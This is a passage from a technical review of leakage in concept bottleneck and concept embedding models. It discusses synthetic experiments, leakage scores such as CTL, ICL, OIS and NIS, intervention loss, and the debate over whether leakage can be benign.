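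A complete entry for a hypothetical CUB model might report a CTL of 0.041, normalised by the label's entropy, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.047 over ten training runs. It would also state that the estimate used 5,800 test images and ten bins with equal numbers of images. If shuffling within annotations still gives a CTL of 0.013, about a third of the reported leakage is due to chance.

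## Controlled experiments on concept bottleneck models

A leakage score is easiest to check on data where the researcher planted the leak. Makonnen and colleagues did this with random numbers to test their estimate of conditional leakage, $I(y;\hat{c} \mid c)$. They built every example in four steps:

1. Draw 500 or 2,500 input features from a normal distribution.
2. Mix the first $b$ features at random into 50 or 200 scores, convert the scores to probabilities, and toss a biased coin for each one. The results are the annotated concepts.
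3. Mix the remaining features into the same number of extra scores, which are the leak. Add them to the scores from step 2 and convert the sums to probabilities. These are the "learned" concepts, although no model has learned anything.
4. Draw one of five labels, with probabilities that depend on both the annotated concepts and the leak.

A larger $b$ leaves fewer features for the leak, so it should lower the estimate. Makonnen and colleagues tried 30 values of $b$ with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 examples and two noise levels, and averaged five runs for each setting. They also compared three classifiers for the estimate: a neural network with one hidden layer, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it).

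The estimates fell as $b$ rose in nearly every configuration. XGBoost gave the steadiest estimates, and they were rarely negative. The neural network worked reasonably well with little noise but became erratic with more. The random forest often gave negative estimates, and with noisy or small datasets its estimates hardly changed with the leak. The paper places all the negative estimates in "the smallest dataset setting (d=500)", but $d$ is the number of features, not examples. If this means 500 examples, the test set had only 75, and a few confident mistakes could push an estimate below zero.

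This experiment tests whether the estimate moves in the right direction, but not whether its size is correct. Makonnen and colleagues did not calculate the true leakage in bits, so an estimator that always returned half the right answer would have passed. They also found generally higher estimates with 50 concepts than with 200, and suggest that a narrower bottleneck creates more potential for leakage. Without the true values, we can't rule out that estimation error caused the difference.

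They also trained joint soft CBMs on 10,000 examples of this kind, and estimated leakage fell as the concept weight $\lambda$ rose. These results all concern conditional leakage, so they don't validate CTL or ICL.

### The oracle and niche impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, deliberately introduced a different kind of leakage, in which each learned concept also encodes the others. They generated 3,000 examples of five mildly related yes-or-no concepts and wrote two sets of values by hand to stand in for learned ones. In the pure set, each concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1 if it is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. In the impure set, they divided each of those ranges into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and put each value in the matching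 slice. Thresholding at 0.5 gives perfect concept accuracy for both sets, but any single value in the impure set is enough to identify all five concepts.

They used these data to test two new scores. The *oracle impurity score* (OIS) measures how well each learned concept predicts every annotated concept, compared with how well the matching annotation does:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bigl(A(\hat{c}_i,c_j)-A(c_i,c_j)\bigr)^2}$$

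where $A(u,c_j)$ is the AUC of a small neural network trained to predict $c_j$ from $u$. The factor of $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The *niche impurity score* (NIS) looks for information spread over several variables:

1. Train a network to predict the annotated concepts from all the learned ones.
2. For each concept, hide every learned variable whose correlation with it is stronger than a threshold.
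3. Record the AUC for that concept using only the remaining variables.
4. Average over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

An NIS of 0.5 means that the remaining variables say nothing about the concept, and 1 means that they determine it.

OIS rose from 0.047 for the pure set to 0.226 for the impure one, and NIS rose from 0.66 to 0.72. The mutual information gap, described earlier, was 0.999 for both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this as support for using a classifier's AUC instead of mutual information. However, the exact gap for the impure set is zero, because every variable determines every concept, so the two highest mutual information values for each concept are always equal. The error was therefore in the estimate of mutual information. Each slice is 0.003 wide, so bins of width 0.05 would put all 16 slices in the same bin. The nearest-neighbour method should work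 much better, since neighbouring values are typically about 0.00003 apart.

OIS also missed most of the leak. The stated correlations imply that a matching annotation predicts another concept with an AUC of 0.58. If the small networks had decoded the slices perfectly, each AUC would have been 1 and OIS would have been about 0.75. The actual OIS was less than a third of that, so OIS measures only what a small network can extract from the slices.

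The high NIS of the pure set probably comes from relationships between the concepts. Four pure variables still help predict a related fifth concept, and NIS doesn't subtract the corresponding value for the annotations.

Both scores also differed between trained models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on ordinary dSprites images of simple shapes, and another on images where the background usually had a colour specific to the class. On ordinary test images, both models predicted the concepts well, but the second predicted the label poorly, even though the concepts determine it. The second model also had the higher OIS and NIS, which suggests that its concept variables had encoded the background.

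Other groups have found OIS useful but limited. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that, on most datasets, methods that did better on a separate robustness measure also had lower OIS. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that neither OIS nor NIS could distinguish models that use the right part of an image to predict a concept from models that use other parts. CTL and ICL share this limitation because they don't use the image either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both OIS and NIS.

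### Hard models as a test for false alarms

Parisini and colleagues carried out the main tests of CTL and ICL, using five datasets:

| Dataset | Input | Annotated concepts | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 7 numbers computed from 3 hidden ones | 3: whether each hidden number is positive | Whether at least two are positive |
| dSprites | Images of a square, ellipse or heart | 5, such as size and position | 8 classes |
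| 3dshapes | Images of a solid in a coloured room | 6, such as wall colour and shape | 12 classes |
| CUB | Photographs of birds | 112 | 200 species |
| HAM10K | 6,498 images of skin lesions | 18 | Benign or malignant |

Each of the three synthetic datasets came in two versions, one with weakly related or unrelated concepts and one with strongly related concepts. With CUB and HAM10K, that makes eight settings.

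They began with hard CBMs, which they consider free of leakage by construction, so any score well above zero would be a false alarm. CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset. OIS was above zero on all of them, and about as high as it was for soft and logit models with a lot of leakage. NIS was high throughout.

This is a problem for reading OIS as an amount of leakage, but it has two explanations that don't involve leakage. OIS is designed to count missing information as impurity, so a hard CBM gets a positive score whenever it makes mistakes about its concepts. OIS also squares the differences, which prevents random errors from cancelling. If every AUC difference is off by 0.02 in a random direction, OIS is 0.04 however many concepts there are.

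NIS also penalises mistakes. Suppose a hard variable mispredicts a balanced concept 10% of the time, and the concepts are unrelated. Its correlation with the concept is 0.8, so it counts as one of the "remaining" variables whenever the threshold is above 0.8. NIS is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$, although no other variable carries any information about the concept.

This test favours CTL. Mistakes usually lower a variable's mutual information with the label, and CTL replaces the resulting negative difference with zero. On CUB, a 3.1% error rate can remove up to 0.2 bits, or 0.026 of the label's entropy, so a smaller false alarm could go unnoticed.

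### Can a hard model leak?

The test assumes that hard CBMs don't leak, but Mahinpei and colleagues report that "even hard concepts representations can encode more information than we intend". They made up meaningless concepts for images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they drew a random plane through the space of pixel values and labelled every image on one side "yes". They then trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones.

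| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Makonnen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The yes-or-no values in this experiment appear to be the concept labels, not a model's predictions of them. If leakage means information beyond the annotation, these labels can't leak, so both CTL and conditional leakage are zero. Mahinpei and colleagues were asking whether a set of concepts gives a model more information than the concepts' meanings suggest. A hundred meaningless labels do, because together they roughly locate an image among the others. This problem lies in the choice of concepts, and comparing $\hat{c}$ with $c$ can't detect it.

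Even under the narrower definition, the leakage of a hard CBM need not be exactly zero. Suppose a model gets black wings right except on one species, where it is always wrong. Anyone who knows the annotation can spot the mistake, and the mistake identifies the species. But a binary variable can leak only through its mistakes, which gives a useful limit:

$$I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) \le H(\hat{c}_i \mid c_i) \le h(e)$$

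where $e$ is the variable's error rate and $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. With an error rate of 3.1%, the limit is 0.2 bits, and with no errors it is zero. A soft variable has no such limit.

Independent training further protects against leakage because the head is trained on the annotations, whereas a head trained on thresholded predictions could learn to exploit the encoder's mistakes. Ragkousis and Parbhoo train their baseline decision tree on the annotations, so they can reasonably assume it is free of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues describe thresholding as an ad hoc way of limiting information, which seems right because it removes legitimate uncertainty along with nearly all the leakage.

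Lockhart and colleagues observed both effects. They repeated the odd-or-even experiment without the two digits that the concepts described. Accuracy was 0.673 with predicted probabilities and 0.505, about chance, with thresholded predictions. To keep the uncertainty, they proposed running the encoder many times with random units switched off, thresholding each prediction and averaging the results. This raised accuracy from 0.519 to 0.952 on the dataset where uncertainty about the concept predicts the label, but left it at 0.497 on the one where the concept is useless.

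### Intervention loss

False alarms are only half the problem, because a score that was always zero would pass the test on hard CBMs. Parisini and colleagues also needed models that do leak, and an independent way to tell how much. They used interventions. Their *intervention loss* is

$$S_{\mathrm{int}} = a_{\mathrm{ref}} - a_{\mathrm{model}}$$

where $a_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives all the annotated concepts, and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a head of the same type trained on those annotations. Subtracting from $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ means that a model isn't blamed for a task that its type of head could never learn. Since every concept is replaced, the order of the corrections doesn't matter. A successfully trained hard CBM has a loss of zero by construction, because its head is the reference head.

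In the bird example, the head that uses only $\hat{c}_1$ has a loss of 0.25, because it gets one of the four kinds of bird wrong after intervention. The head that uses both variables has a loss of 0 with the same encoder, so no score based only on the encoder can predict intervention loss perfectly.

The next table shows three pairs of models that Parisini and colleagues chose because ordinary accuracy figures can't tell them apart.

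| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, $\lambda=5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda=5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda=5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Soft, $\lambda=0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

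When the second of the 3dshapes models mentioned at the start is given the correct concepts, its accuracy falls from 1.000 to 0.326. Always guessing the most common class would score about 0.125, so the model's head still gets some information from the annotated concepts, but not much.

CTL and ICL ranked all three pairs correctly with little uncertainty. The confidence intervals for OIS were too wide to rank any of them, and NIS tended to be higher for the model that leaked less. The pairs show that models with the same accuracy can leak very different amounts and that CTL and ICL can detect the difference. But three selected pairs can't show how often the scores would rank models correctly.

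Another definition of leakage also fails to distinguish the two 3dshapes models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. The true concepts in 3dshapes determine the label, so the best possible accuracy is 1.000 and both models have zero leakage by this definition. Like conditional leakage, this measure cannot detect leakage when the concept set is complete.

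### How closely the scores follow intervention loss

For a broader test, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with six to nine concept weights per dataset, training each combination five times. This gave 60 models for each version of TabularToy and dSprites, 70 for each version of 3dshapes, and 90 each for CUB and HAM10K. They then correlated each score with intervention loss across the models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the score and the loss were unrelated.

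| Setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 (0.003) | 0.69 (0.014) | 0.49 (0.12) |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 (0.049) | 0.51 (0.11) | 0.27 (0.41) |
| dSprites, unrelated | 0.83 (0.001) | 0.68 (0.015) | 0.70 (0.011) |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 (0.019) | 0.48 (0.12) | 0.55 (0.074) |
| 3dshapes, unrelated | 0.84 (<0.001) | 0.86 (<0.001) | 0.82 (<0.001) |
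| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 (<0.001) | 0.69 (0.035) | 0.70 (0.007) |
| CUB | 0.72 (0.009) | 0.67 (0.021) | 0.44 (0.11) |
| HAM10K | 0.49 (0.018) | 0.41 (0.054) | −0.06 (0.77) |

CTL does best overall, with a higher correlation than OIS in all eight settings and a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold in each. ICL has a higher correlation than OIS in five settings and a slightly lower one in the other three, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS. ICL's p-value is below 0.05 in five of the eight settings.

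The strength of the relationship between the score and intervention loss varies a lot. For CTL, the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in intervention loss associated with the score, is 71% on 3dshapes with unrelated concepts and 52% on CUB, but only 24% on HAM10K, the one medical dataset. Four of the eight CTL results also have p-values between 0.009 and 0.049, which miss the stricter threshold of 0.006 that accounts for running eight tests.

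The reported p-values don't seem to count five runs of the same design as five separate models, which would make the p-values too small. TabularToy has 12 designs, and the reported p-value of 0.003 for a correlation of 0.75 is close to what 12 independent models would give. With 60 independent models, the same correlation would have a p-value of less than one in a billion.

The concept weight $\lambda$ is a more serious concern. Within each setting, the designs differ only in $\lambda$ and in whether the learned concepts are probabilities or logits. Lowering $\lambda$ tends to increase both leakage and intervention loss, so CTL would correlate with intervention loss even if it added no information beyond $\lambda$. A stronger test would compare models with the same $\lambda$ and encoding to see whether those with higher CTL lose more accuracy under intervention.

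All three correlations are weaker when the concepts are strongly related. This may be because related annotations already share information about the label, which leaves less for a variable to leak.

### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues then used CTL and ICL to test four possible causes of leakage.

**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. On TabularToy with $\lambda$ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of five training runs reached a task accuracy above 90%. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again at very high values of $\lambda$, to well above its minimum. A designer therefore has to search for a suitable range of $\lambda$ rather than simply choose a large value.

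An overly expressive concept encoding can increase leakage. With a low $\lambda$, logit and soft models leaked about equally. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage less in logit models, and the lowest leakage they reached was higher. Two other groups found similar effects with different methods. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a logit and a soft CBM that had similar accuracy on dSprites. The logit model had higher OIS and NIS, and random interventions lowered its accuracy but raised the soft model's. Mahinpei and colleagues trained encoders on a small synthetic dataset without using the task. A head given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for one given predicted probabilities and 95.9% for one given unbounded scores.

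**Missing concepts.** The researchers removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset and trained soft CBMs with low, medium and high $\lambda$. A head trained on the annotations had an accuracy of at least 0.999 with all the concepts, and the table shows how much removing concepts lowered this accuracy.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 0.786 |
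| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 0.655 |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 0.840 |

Removing concepts increased leakage, as measured by the Leakage Criterion, in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and $\lambda$. The task accuracies are consistent with this result. Models with missing concepts were about as accurate as models with all of them when $\lambda$ was low, so they must have obtained the missing information elsewhere, but their accuracy fell when $\lambda$ was high. However, CTL for the reduced CUB model averages over 22 variables instead of 112, so part of any difference in CTL could reflect which attributes remained.

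Leakage also occurs when no concepts are missing. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three independent concepts, a joint model with all three still had variables that predicted concepts other than their own, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 (chance is 0.5). When a concept was missing, adding a spare, unannotated variable did not prevent leakage. The spare variable did not consistently capture the missing concept, and the two annotated variables still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

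**A head that is too simple.** Parisini and colleagues gave soft CBMs a linear head and added nonlinear terms to the tasks, so that predictions would improve if the encoder did part of the head's computation. Leakage increased in seven of nine combinations of dataset and $\lambda$, and a high $\lambda$ generally wasn't enough to prevent it. A linear head trained on the annotations had an accuracy of 0.687 on the new TabularToy task, 0.807 on dSprites and 0.859 on 3dshapes.

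The TabularToy result is puzzling. According to the formula in the paper, the new label is positive when

$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \ge 2$$

This holds exactly when $c_3$ is present along with at least one of $c_1$ and $c_2$. A linear head can compute this perfectly by checking whether $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3$ is at least 3. It can therefore exceed an accuracy of 0.687 on this task, so either the experiment used a different formula or the head did not train properly. Three of the nine combinations use TabularToy, so seven out of nine overstates the evidence for this cause.

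Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide some independent support. When they shrank the encoder or the head of a CBM on TabularToy, OIS rose, and shrinking the encoder raised it more. Concept accuracy also fell, and OIS counts missing information, so some of the rise probably reflects concepts that the model failed to learn. They also compared two logit CBMs on dSprites that differed only in head size. The one with the smaller head had higher OIS and NIS, and interventions reduced its accuracy.

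### How good a yardstick is intervention loss?

Parisini and colleagues validate CTL and ICL against intervention loss, which they acknowledge misses some leakage. They say that a model that does badly under intervention has certainly leaked, but one that does well may have leaked too. A model with a high CTL and no intervention loss therefore weakens the correlation, even if its high CTL correctly reflects leakage. The correlations in the table mainly show how well the scores predict one consequence of leakage, so they could understate how well the scores measure leakage itself.

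I also doubt that poor performance under intervention always proves leakage. Suppose a soft variable is 0.3 whenever its concept is absent and 0.7 whenever it is present. It carries exactly the same information as the annotation, so nothing has leaked. But the head was trained only on 0.3 and 0.7, and a nonlinear head could behave unpredictably when a user enters 0 or 1. The concept loss pushes values towards 0 and 1, so this mismatch should matter most when $\lambda$ is low, which is also when models leak most. Training a new head on thresholded values from the same encoder would help to separate the effect of leakage from that of unfamiliar inputs.

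Intervention loss is a poorer guide to leakage outside ordinary CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga points to several models that are built to allow leakage and respond to interventions at least as well as CBMs with very little leakage. Parisini and colleagues likewise say that intervention loss does not measure leakage in concept embedding models.

For an ordinary CBM, intervention loss also takes less computation than the scores, since it only requires running the head on the annotations and training one reference head. It doesn't require making corrections one at a time in a carefully chosen order, which takes a lot of computation. CTL and ICL are worth the extra work if they identify which concepts leak, or find leakage that interventions miss. Parisini and colleagues show that the scores differ between concepts within a model. Planting a leak of known size in one variable and checking that its CTL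 matches could test whether those differences are correct.

Independent groups have confirmed some of these findings. Makonnen and colleagues found the effect of $\lambda$ in simulations, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found the difference between logits and probabilities, both using other measures of leakage. The correlations between CTL, ICL and intervention loss come from one group using its own code. Several later papers calculate the scores for new models, including Moreau and colleagues, *Measuring What Matters*, *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). These papers show that other researchers find the scores practical, but they use the scores to compare models and do not repeat the experiments that validated them.

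## Concepts represented as vectors, and the dispute over whether leakage is a fault

The experiments so far tested models whose learned concepts are single numbers. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a vector, which can make them more accurate when annotations are missing but also allows more leakage. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the designers of CEMs, replies that some leakage is necessary and can be harmless.

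### How a concept embedding model works

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the design. For the concept "black wings" and one photograph, the model works as follows:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers that all the concepts share.
2. Two small layers turn this list into two vectors, $\hat{c}^+$ for "the wings are black" and $\hat{c}^-$ for "the wings are not black". On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers.
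3. A scoring layer reads both vectors and outputs the probability $\hat{p}$ that the wings are black. The concept loss applies only to this probability.
4. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the probability: $\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-$.
5. The head, a linear layer, predicts the species from the mixed vectors of all the concepts. On CUB it receives 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a soft CBM.

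Both vectors depend on the photograph. The model can assign black wings a probability of exactly 1 for both a crow and a raven and still pass different vectors to the head, so a user who sees the probability may learn little about what the head receives.

An intervention sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0. If the model gives a black-winged bird a 0.1 probability of having black wings, the correction replaces $0.1\hat{c}^+ + 0.9\hat{c}^-$ with $\hat{c}^+$. In a soft CBM, a correction overwrites the concept's number and any information leaked into it, but in a CEM the new vector can carry leaked information of its own.

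To make the head respond to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also intervene at random during training, a method they call *RandInt*. Each time the model processes an image, it has a 0.25 chance of replacing each probability with the annotated value. When it does, the task error trains only the vector that matches the annotation.

They compared CEMs with soft CBMs, ordinary networks and *hybrid* CBMs, which add unannotated variables alongside the annotated concepts. Each cell below shows task accuracy followed by a concept alignment score, both in percent. The next part explains the alignment score.

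| Dataset | Ordinary network | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 / 79.7 | 51.4 / 99.9 | 99.2 / 98.5 | 99.2 / 98.8 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 / 63.0 | 98.4 / 97.8 | 98.7 / 73.8 | 98.4 / 97.6 |
| Dot | 97.6 / 57.3 | 48.2 / 87.9 | 96.7 / 72.7 | 97.1 / 96.0 |
| CUB | 73.4 / 82.1 | 73.0 / 80.8 | 70.7 / 83.2 | 77.1 / 86.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 / 71.7 | 25.1 / 75.6 | 30.2 / 77.5 | 30.6 / 79.5 |

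The synthetic tasks show that the CEM's extra accuracy comes from computation in its encoder. In XOR, the two concepts determine the label, but a linear head can't compute XOR from two yes-or-no values, so the soft CBM stays near chance. The CEM's encoder can compute XOR itself and pass on the result.

In Dot, the label is whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction, and each concept records which side of a line one arrow points to. Two arrows on the same side point in broadly the same direction three times in four, so no head given only the annotations could exceed 75% accuracy. The CEM reaches 97.1%, so it must use information that the annotations don't contain.

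### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy applies to the probability $\hat{p}$ but not to the vector that the head reads. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed the *concept alignment score*, which measures whether images with similar vectors also share the concept:

1. Take the learned vectors for one concept on all $N$ test images.
2. Sort them into $\rho$ clusters by distance. The researchers used k-medoids, a method that builds each cluster around one of the data points.
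3. Compute $1 - H(c_i \mid \Pi_i)/H(c_i)$, where $\Pi_i$ is the cluster that an image falls into. The result is 1 if every cluster contains only birds with black wings or only birds without them.
4. Repeat with more clusters, from 2 up to about $N$ in steps of 50, and average the results.
5. Average over the concepts.

The quantity in step 3 equals $I(\Pi_i;c_i)/H(c_i)$, which is the own-concept score of the cluster number. Like any own-concept score, it measures whether the vector carries its concept but does not detect anything else the vector carries.

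The Trigonometry results show the difference. The label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the relevant concepts record only the sign of each number. When the signs differ, the annotations don't determine the label, so accuracy based on them alone is again at most 75%. The soft CBM reached 98.4%, so its probabilities must have leaked information about the sizes of the numbers, yet its alignment score was 97.8%.

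Averaging over cluster counts also raises the score expected by chance. With as many clusters as images, every cluster is pure whatever the vectors contain. With two images per cluster and a concept present in half the images, half the clusters would be pure by chance. A vector unrelated to such a concept would score about 0.5 if the clusters were similar in size. For a concept present in one image in ten, the chance score is nearer 0.6. The ordinary network's score of 57.3% on Dot is therefore close to chance.

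On CUB, the ordinary network scored higher on alignment than the soft CBM, although it was not trained on concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because many attributes occur only in particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by attribute. This explanation is very plausible because CUB's annotations depend only on species, but that dependence also means that a high score on CUB can reflect species information in every vector.

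The hybrid models' low scores on Trigonometry and Dot also need careful interpretation, because the researchers represented each concept by its own number plus all the unannotated variables. On Dot, the concept's own number is one of 255, so the other 254 largely determine which images are close together. The score could therefore be low even if the concept's own number were perfectly accurate.

They also plotted the vectors for "has white wings" on CUB. The vectors formed two groups, one for each value of the concept, with smaller groups of similar species inside. In 2022 this looked like a useful hierarchy. Parisini and colleagues found comparable groupings by task label on other datasets, but treat them as leakage. In both interpretations, the vector contains information about its concept and a good deal about the label.

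### What the information-plane plots showed

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used information-plane plots to explain the accuracy of CEMs. The estimated information about the input kept rising during training for CEMs and hybrid models, but tended to fall eventually for CBMs with one number per concept. The researchers concluded that narrow bottlenecks force a model to discard useful information and that vectors avoid this.

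The conclusion about capacity is reasonable, but the plots are weak evidence for it. As in the earlier information-plane dispute, the estimates are finite only because the researchers added noise to the learned concepts. They set the noise variance to the number of dimensions divided by 100, to offset the estimate's growth with dimension. On CUB, this gives a standard deviation of 4.2 for a CEM and 1.06 for a soft CBM, which is larger than the entire range of a probability. Each estimate therefore depends on how widely the model spreads its values relative to the noise, and the amount of noise differs between models.

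### Normalised mutual information for vectors

CTL can't be applied to these vectors, because it would subtract an estimate for a yes-or-no value from an estimate for a vector of 16 numbers. The nearest-neighbour estimator has a different bias for each, and the difference in bias could look like leakage or hide it. ICL has the same problem.

Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the annotated baseline. They report the mixed vectors' average scores for the label, for other concepts and for their own concept. They represent the other concept by its annotation instead of its learned vector, which keeps the estimate to 17 dimensions rather than 32.

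Without a baseline, we can't tell from a label score of 0.6 how much of the information has leaked. Comparing two CEMs trained on the same data is more informative, because the annotation's label score is the same for both, and subtracting it would not change the difference between their scores. The comparison still requires vectors of the same length and similar estimation errors.

The earlier method of shuffling within annotations would give a baseline of the right dimension if a researcher shuffled whole vectors instead of single numbers.

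Parisini and colleagues report two main patterns across CEMs with different settings.

The label score closely followed task accuracy, while concept accuracy followed neither. They infer that CEMs rely heavily on leaked label information. The link between label score and task accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the head's only input is these vectors, and it can't be accurate unless they are informative about the label. The lack of any relationship with concept accuracy is stronger evidence, as is an experiment in the 2022 paper, where a CEM trained with 28 of CUB's 112 attributes had a task accuracy of 76.8%, almost the same as with all of them.

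Second, raising the concept weight $\lambda$ or the rate of random interventions in CEMs increased the own-concept score, as intended, but also the other-concept score. In CBMs, by contrast, stronger supervision reduced interconcept leakage. Parisini and colleagues found no CEM settings that both improved concept learning and reduced this leakage.

Related concepts could produce some of this rise without leakage. Suppose two concepts are each present in half the images and agree nine times in ten. A variable that gets the first concept wrong 10% of the time, at random, has an own-concept score of 0.53 and an other-concept score of 0.32. If the variable becomes perfectly accurate, the scores rise to 1 and 0.53. The other-concept score rises only because the variable tracks its own concept better. This can't happen when the concepts are unrelated, so datasets with unrelated concepts provide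 a clearer test of leakage.

They also computed CTL and ICL on the probabilities $\hat{p}$, which are single numbers. Both scores fell as supervision increased, much as in CBMs. A researcher who tested only the probabilities could therefore conclude that leakage was disappearing, even though the vectors carried increasing amounts of information about other concepts.

### Alignment leakage

Random interventions can create a further difference between the two vectors. For a black-winged bird, $\hat{c}^+$ is the *aligned* vector because it matches the annotation, and $\hat{c}^-$ is unaligned. After a correct intervention, the head always receives the aligned vector. Training with interventions therefore rewards the model for putting more label information into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage* and measure it with

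$$A = \bigl[s(\hat{c}^{+}_{\text{aligned}}) - s(\hat{c}^{+}_{\text{unaligned}})\bigr] + \bigl[s(\hat{c}^{-}_{\text{aligned}}) - s(\hat{c}^{-}_{\text{unaligned}})\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the label score, averaged over concepts. The score lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value means that aligned vectors carry more label information.

Both brackets are necessary because the aligned and unaligned groups can differ in size. If 20 of CUB's 200 species have black wings, $\hat{c}^+$ is aligned only for those 20 and unaligned for the other 180. The smaller group has less label information, which could make the first bracket negative without any real difference between the vectors. For $\hat{c}^-$, the 180 species are aligned and the 20 are unaligned, so the effect cancels.

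The score was clearly above zero on TabularToy and CUB, and higher when $\lambda$ and the intervention rate were high. This effect did not appear on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K, so it isn't a general property of CEMs.

Parisini and colleagues suggest that something like alignment leakage may explain why CEMs trained with random interventions often respond well to corrections. If the correct vector contains more information about the species, switching to it can improve the prediction even if the head makes little use of the concept. This explanation works best when the model already favours the correct value, for example when a correction raises a probability from 0.7 to 1. It is less clear for mistakes, because an encoder that misclassifies black wings as brown is unlikely to put species information into the "black" vector. Comparing corrections of wrong concept predictions with corrections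 of uncertain ones would help settle this.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't deny that CEMs leak. He considers incomplete concept sets normal outside benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. He argues that if the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack ($I(y;x \mid c) > 0$), a model can use that information only by leaking it.

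His condition for interconcept leakage, $I(\hat{c}_i;c_j) > I(c_i;c_j)$, compares a learned concept with another concept's annotation, whereas ICL compares two learned concepts. Neither this condition nor his condition for task leakage separates useful leakage from harmful leakage, so he adds a definition of *benign leakage*. It divides each learned concept into a part $\bar{c}_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

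- *Sufficiency:* $I(y;R \mid c) \approx I(y;x \mid c)$. The residual parts together carry everything the image adds to the concepts about the label.
- *Localisation:* $I(y;\bar{c}_i \mid R_i,\hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y;c_i \mid c_{-i})$. The part that a correction changes adds as much about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

A model that meets the sufficiency condition exactly gets a 1, the worst possible value, on the normalised scale that Makonnen and colleagues suggested for conditional leakage. The two papers disagree about whether the same quantity should be large or small.

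In the hybrid version of the biopsy example, $\bar{c}$ would hold the tumour grade and $R$ would hold signs that the cancer has spread. Correcting the grade would leave the signs of spread unchanged. This answers one complaint about leakage, that a correction destroys hidden information the head depends on. An ordinary soft CBM has no residual part, so the complaint still applies to it.

Localisation is a weaker requirement when concepts are redundant. If every bird has exactly one of several wing colours, the other colours determine whether its wings are black, so $I(y;c_i \mid c_{-i})$ is zero. The part of the representation for black wings can then satisfy the condition perfectly even if it never changes, because a constant part also adds no information about the label.

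Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency by adding a term to the usual training loss. This *full-intervention loss*, $L_{\mathrm{int}}$, is the task loss after replacing every concept with its annotated value. (It differs from the intervention loss $S_{\mathrm{int}}$ of Parisini and colleagues, which is a drop in accuracy that they measure after training.) If the head can represent the true probabilities and the correction leaves $c$ and $R$ cleanly separated, the lowest cross-entropy loss that any head can reach is

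$$H(y \mid c,R) = H(y \mid c) - I(y;R \mid c)$$

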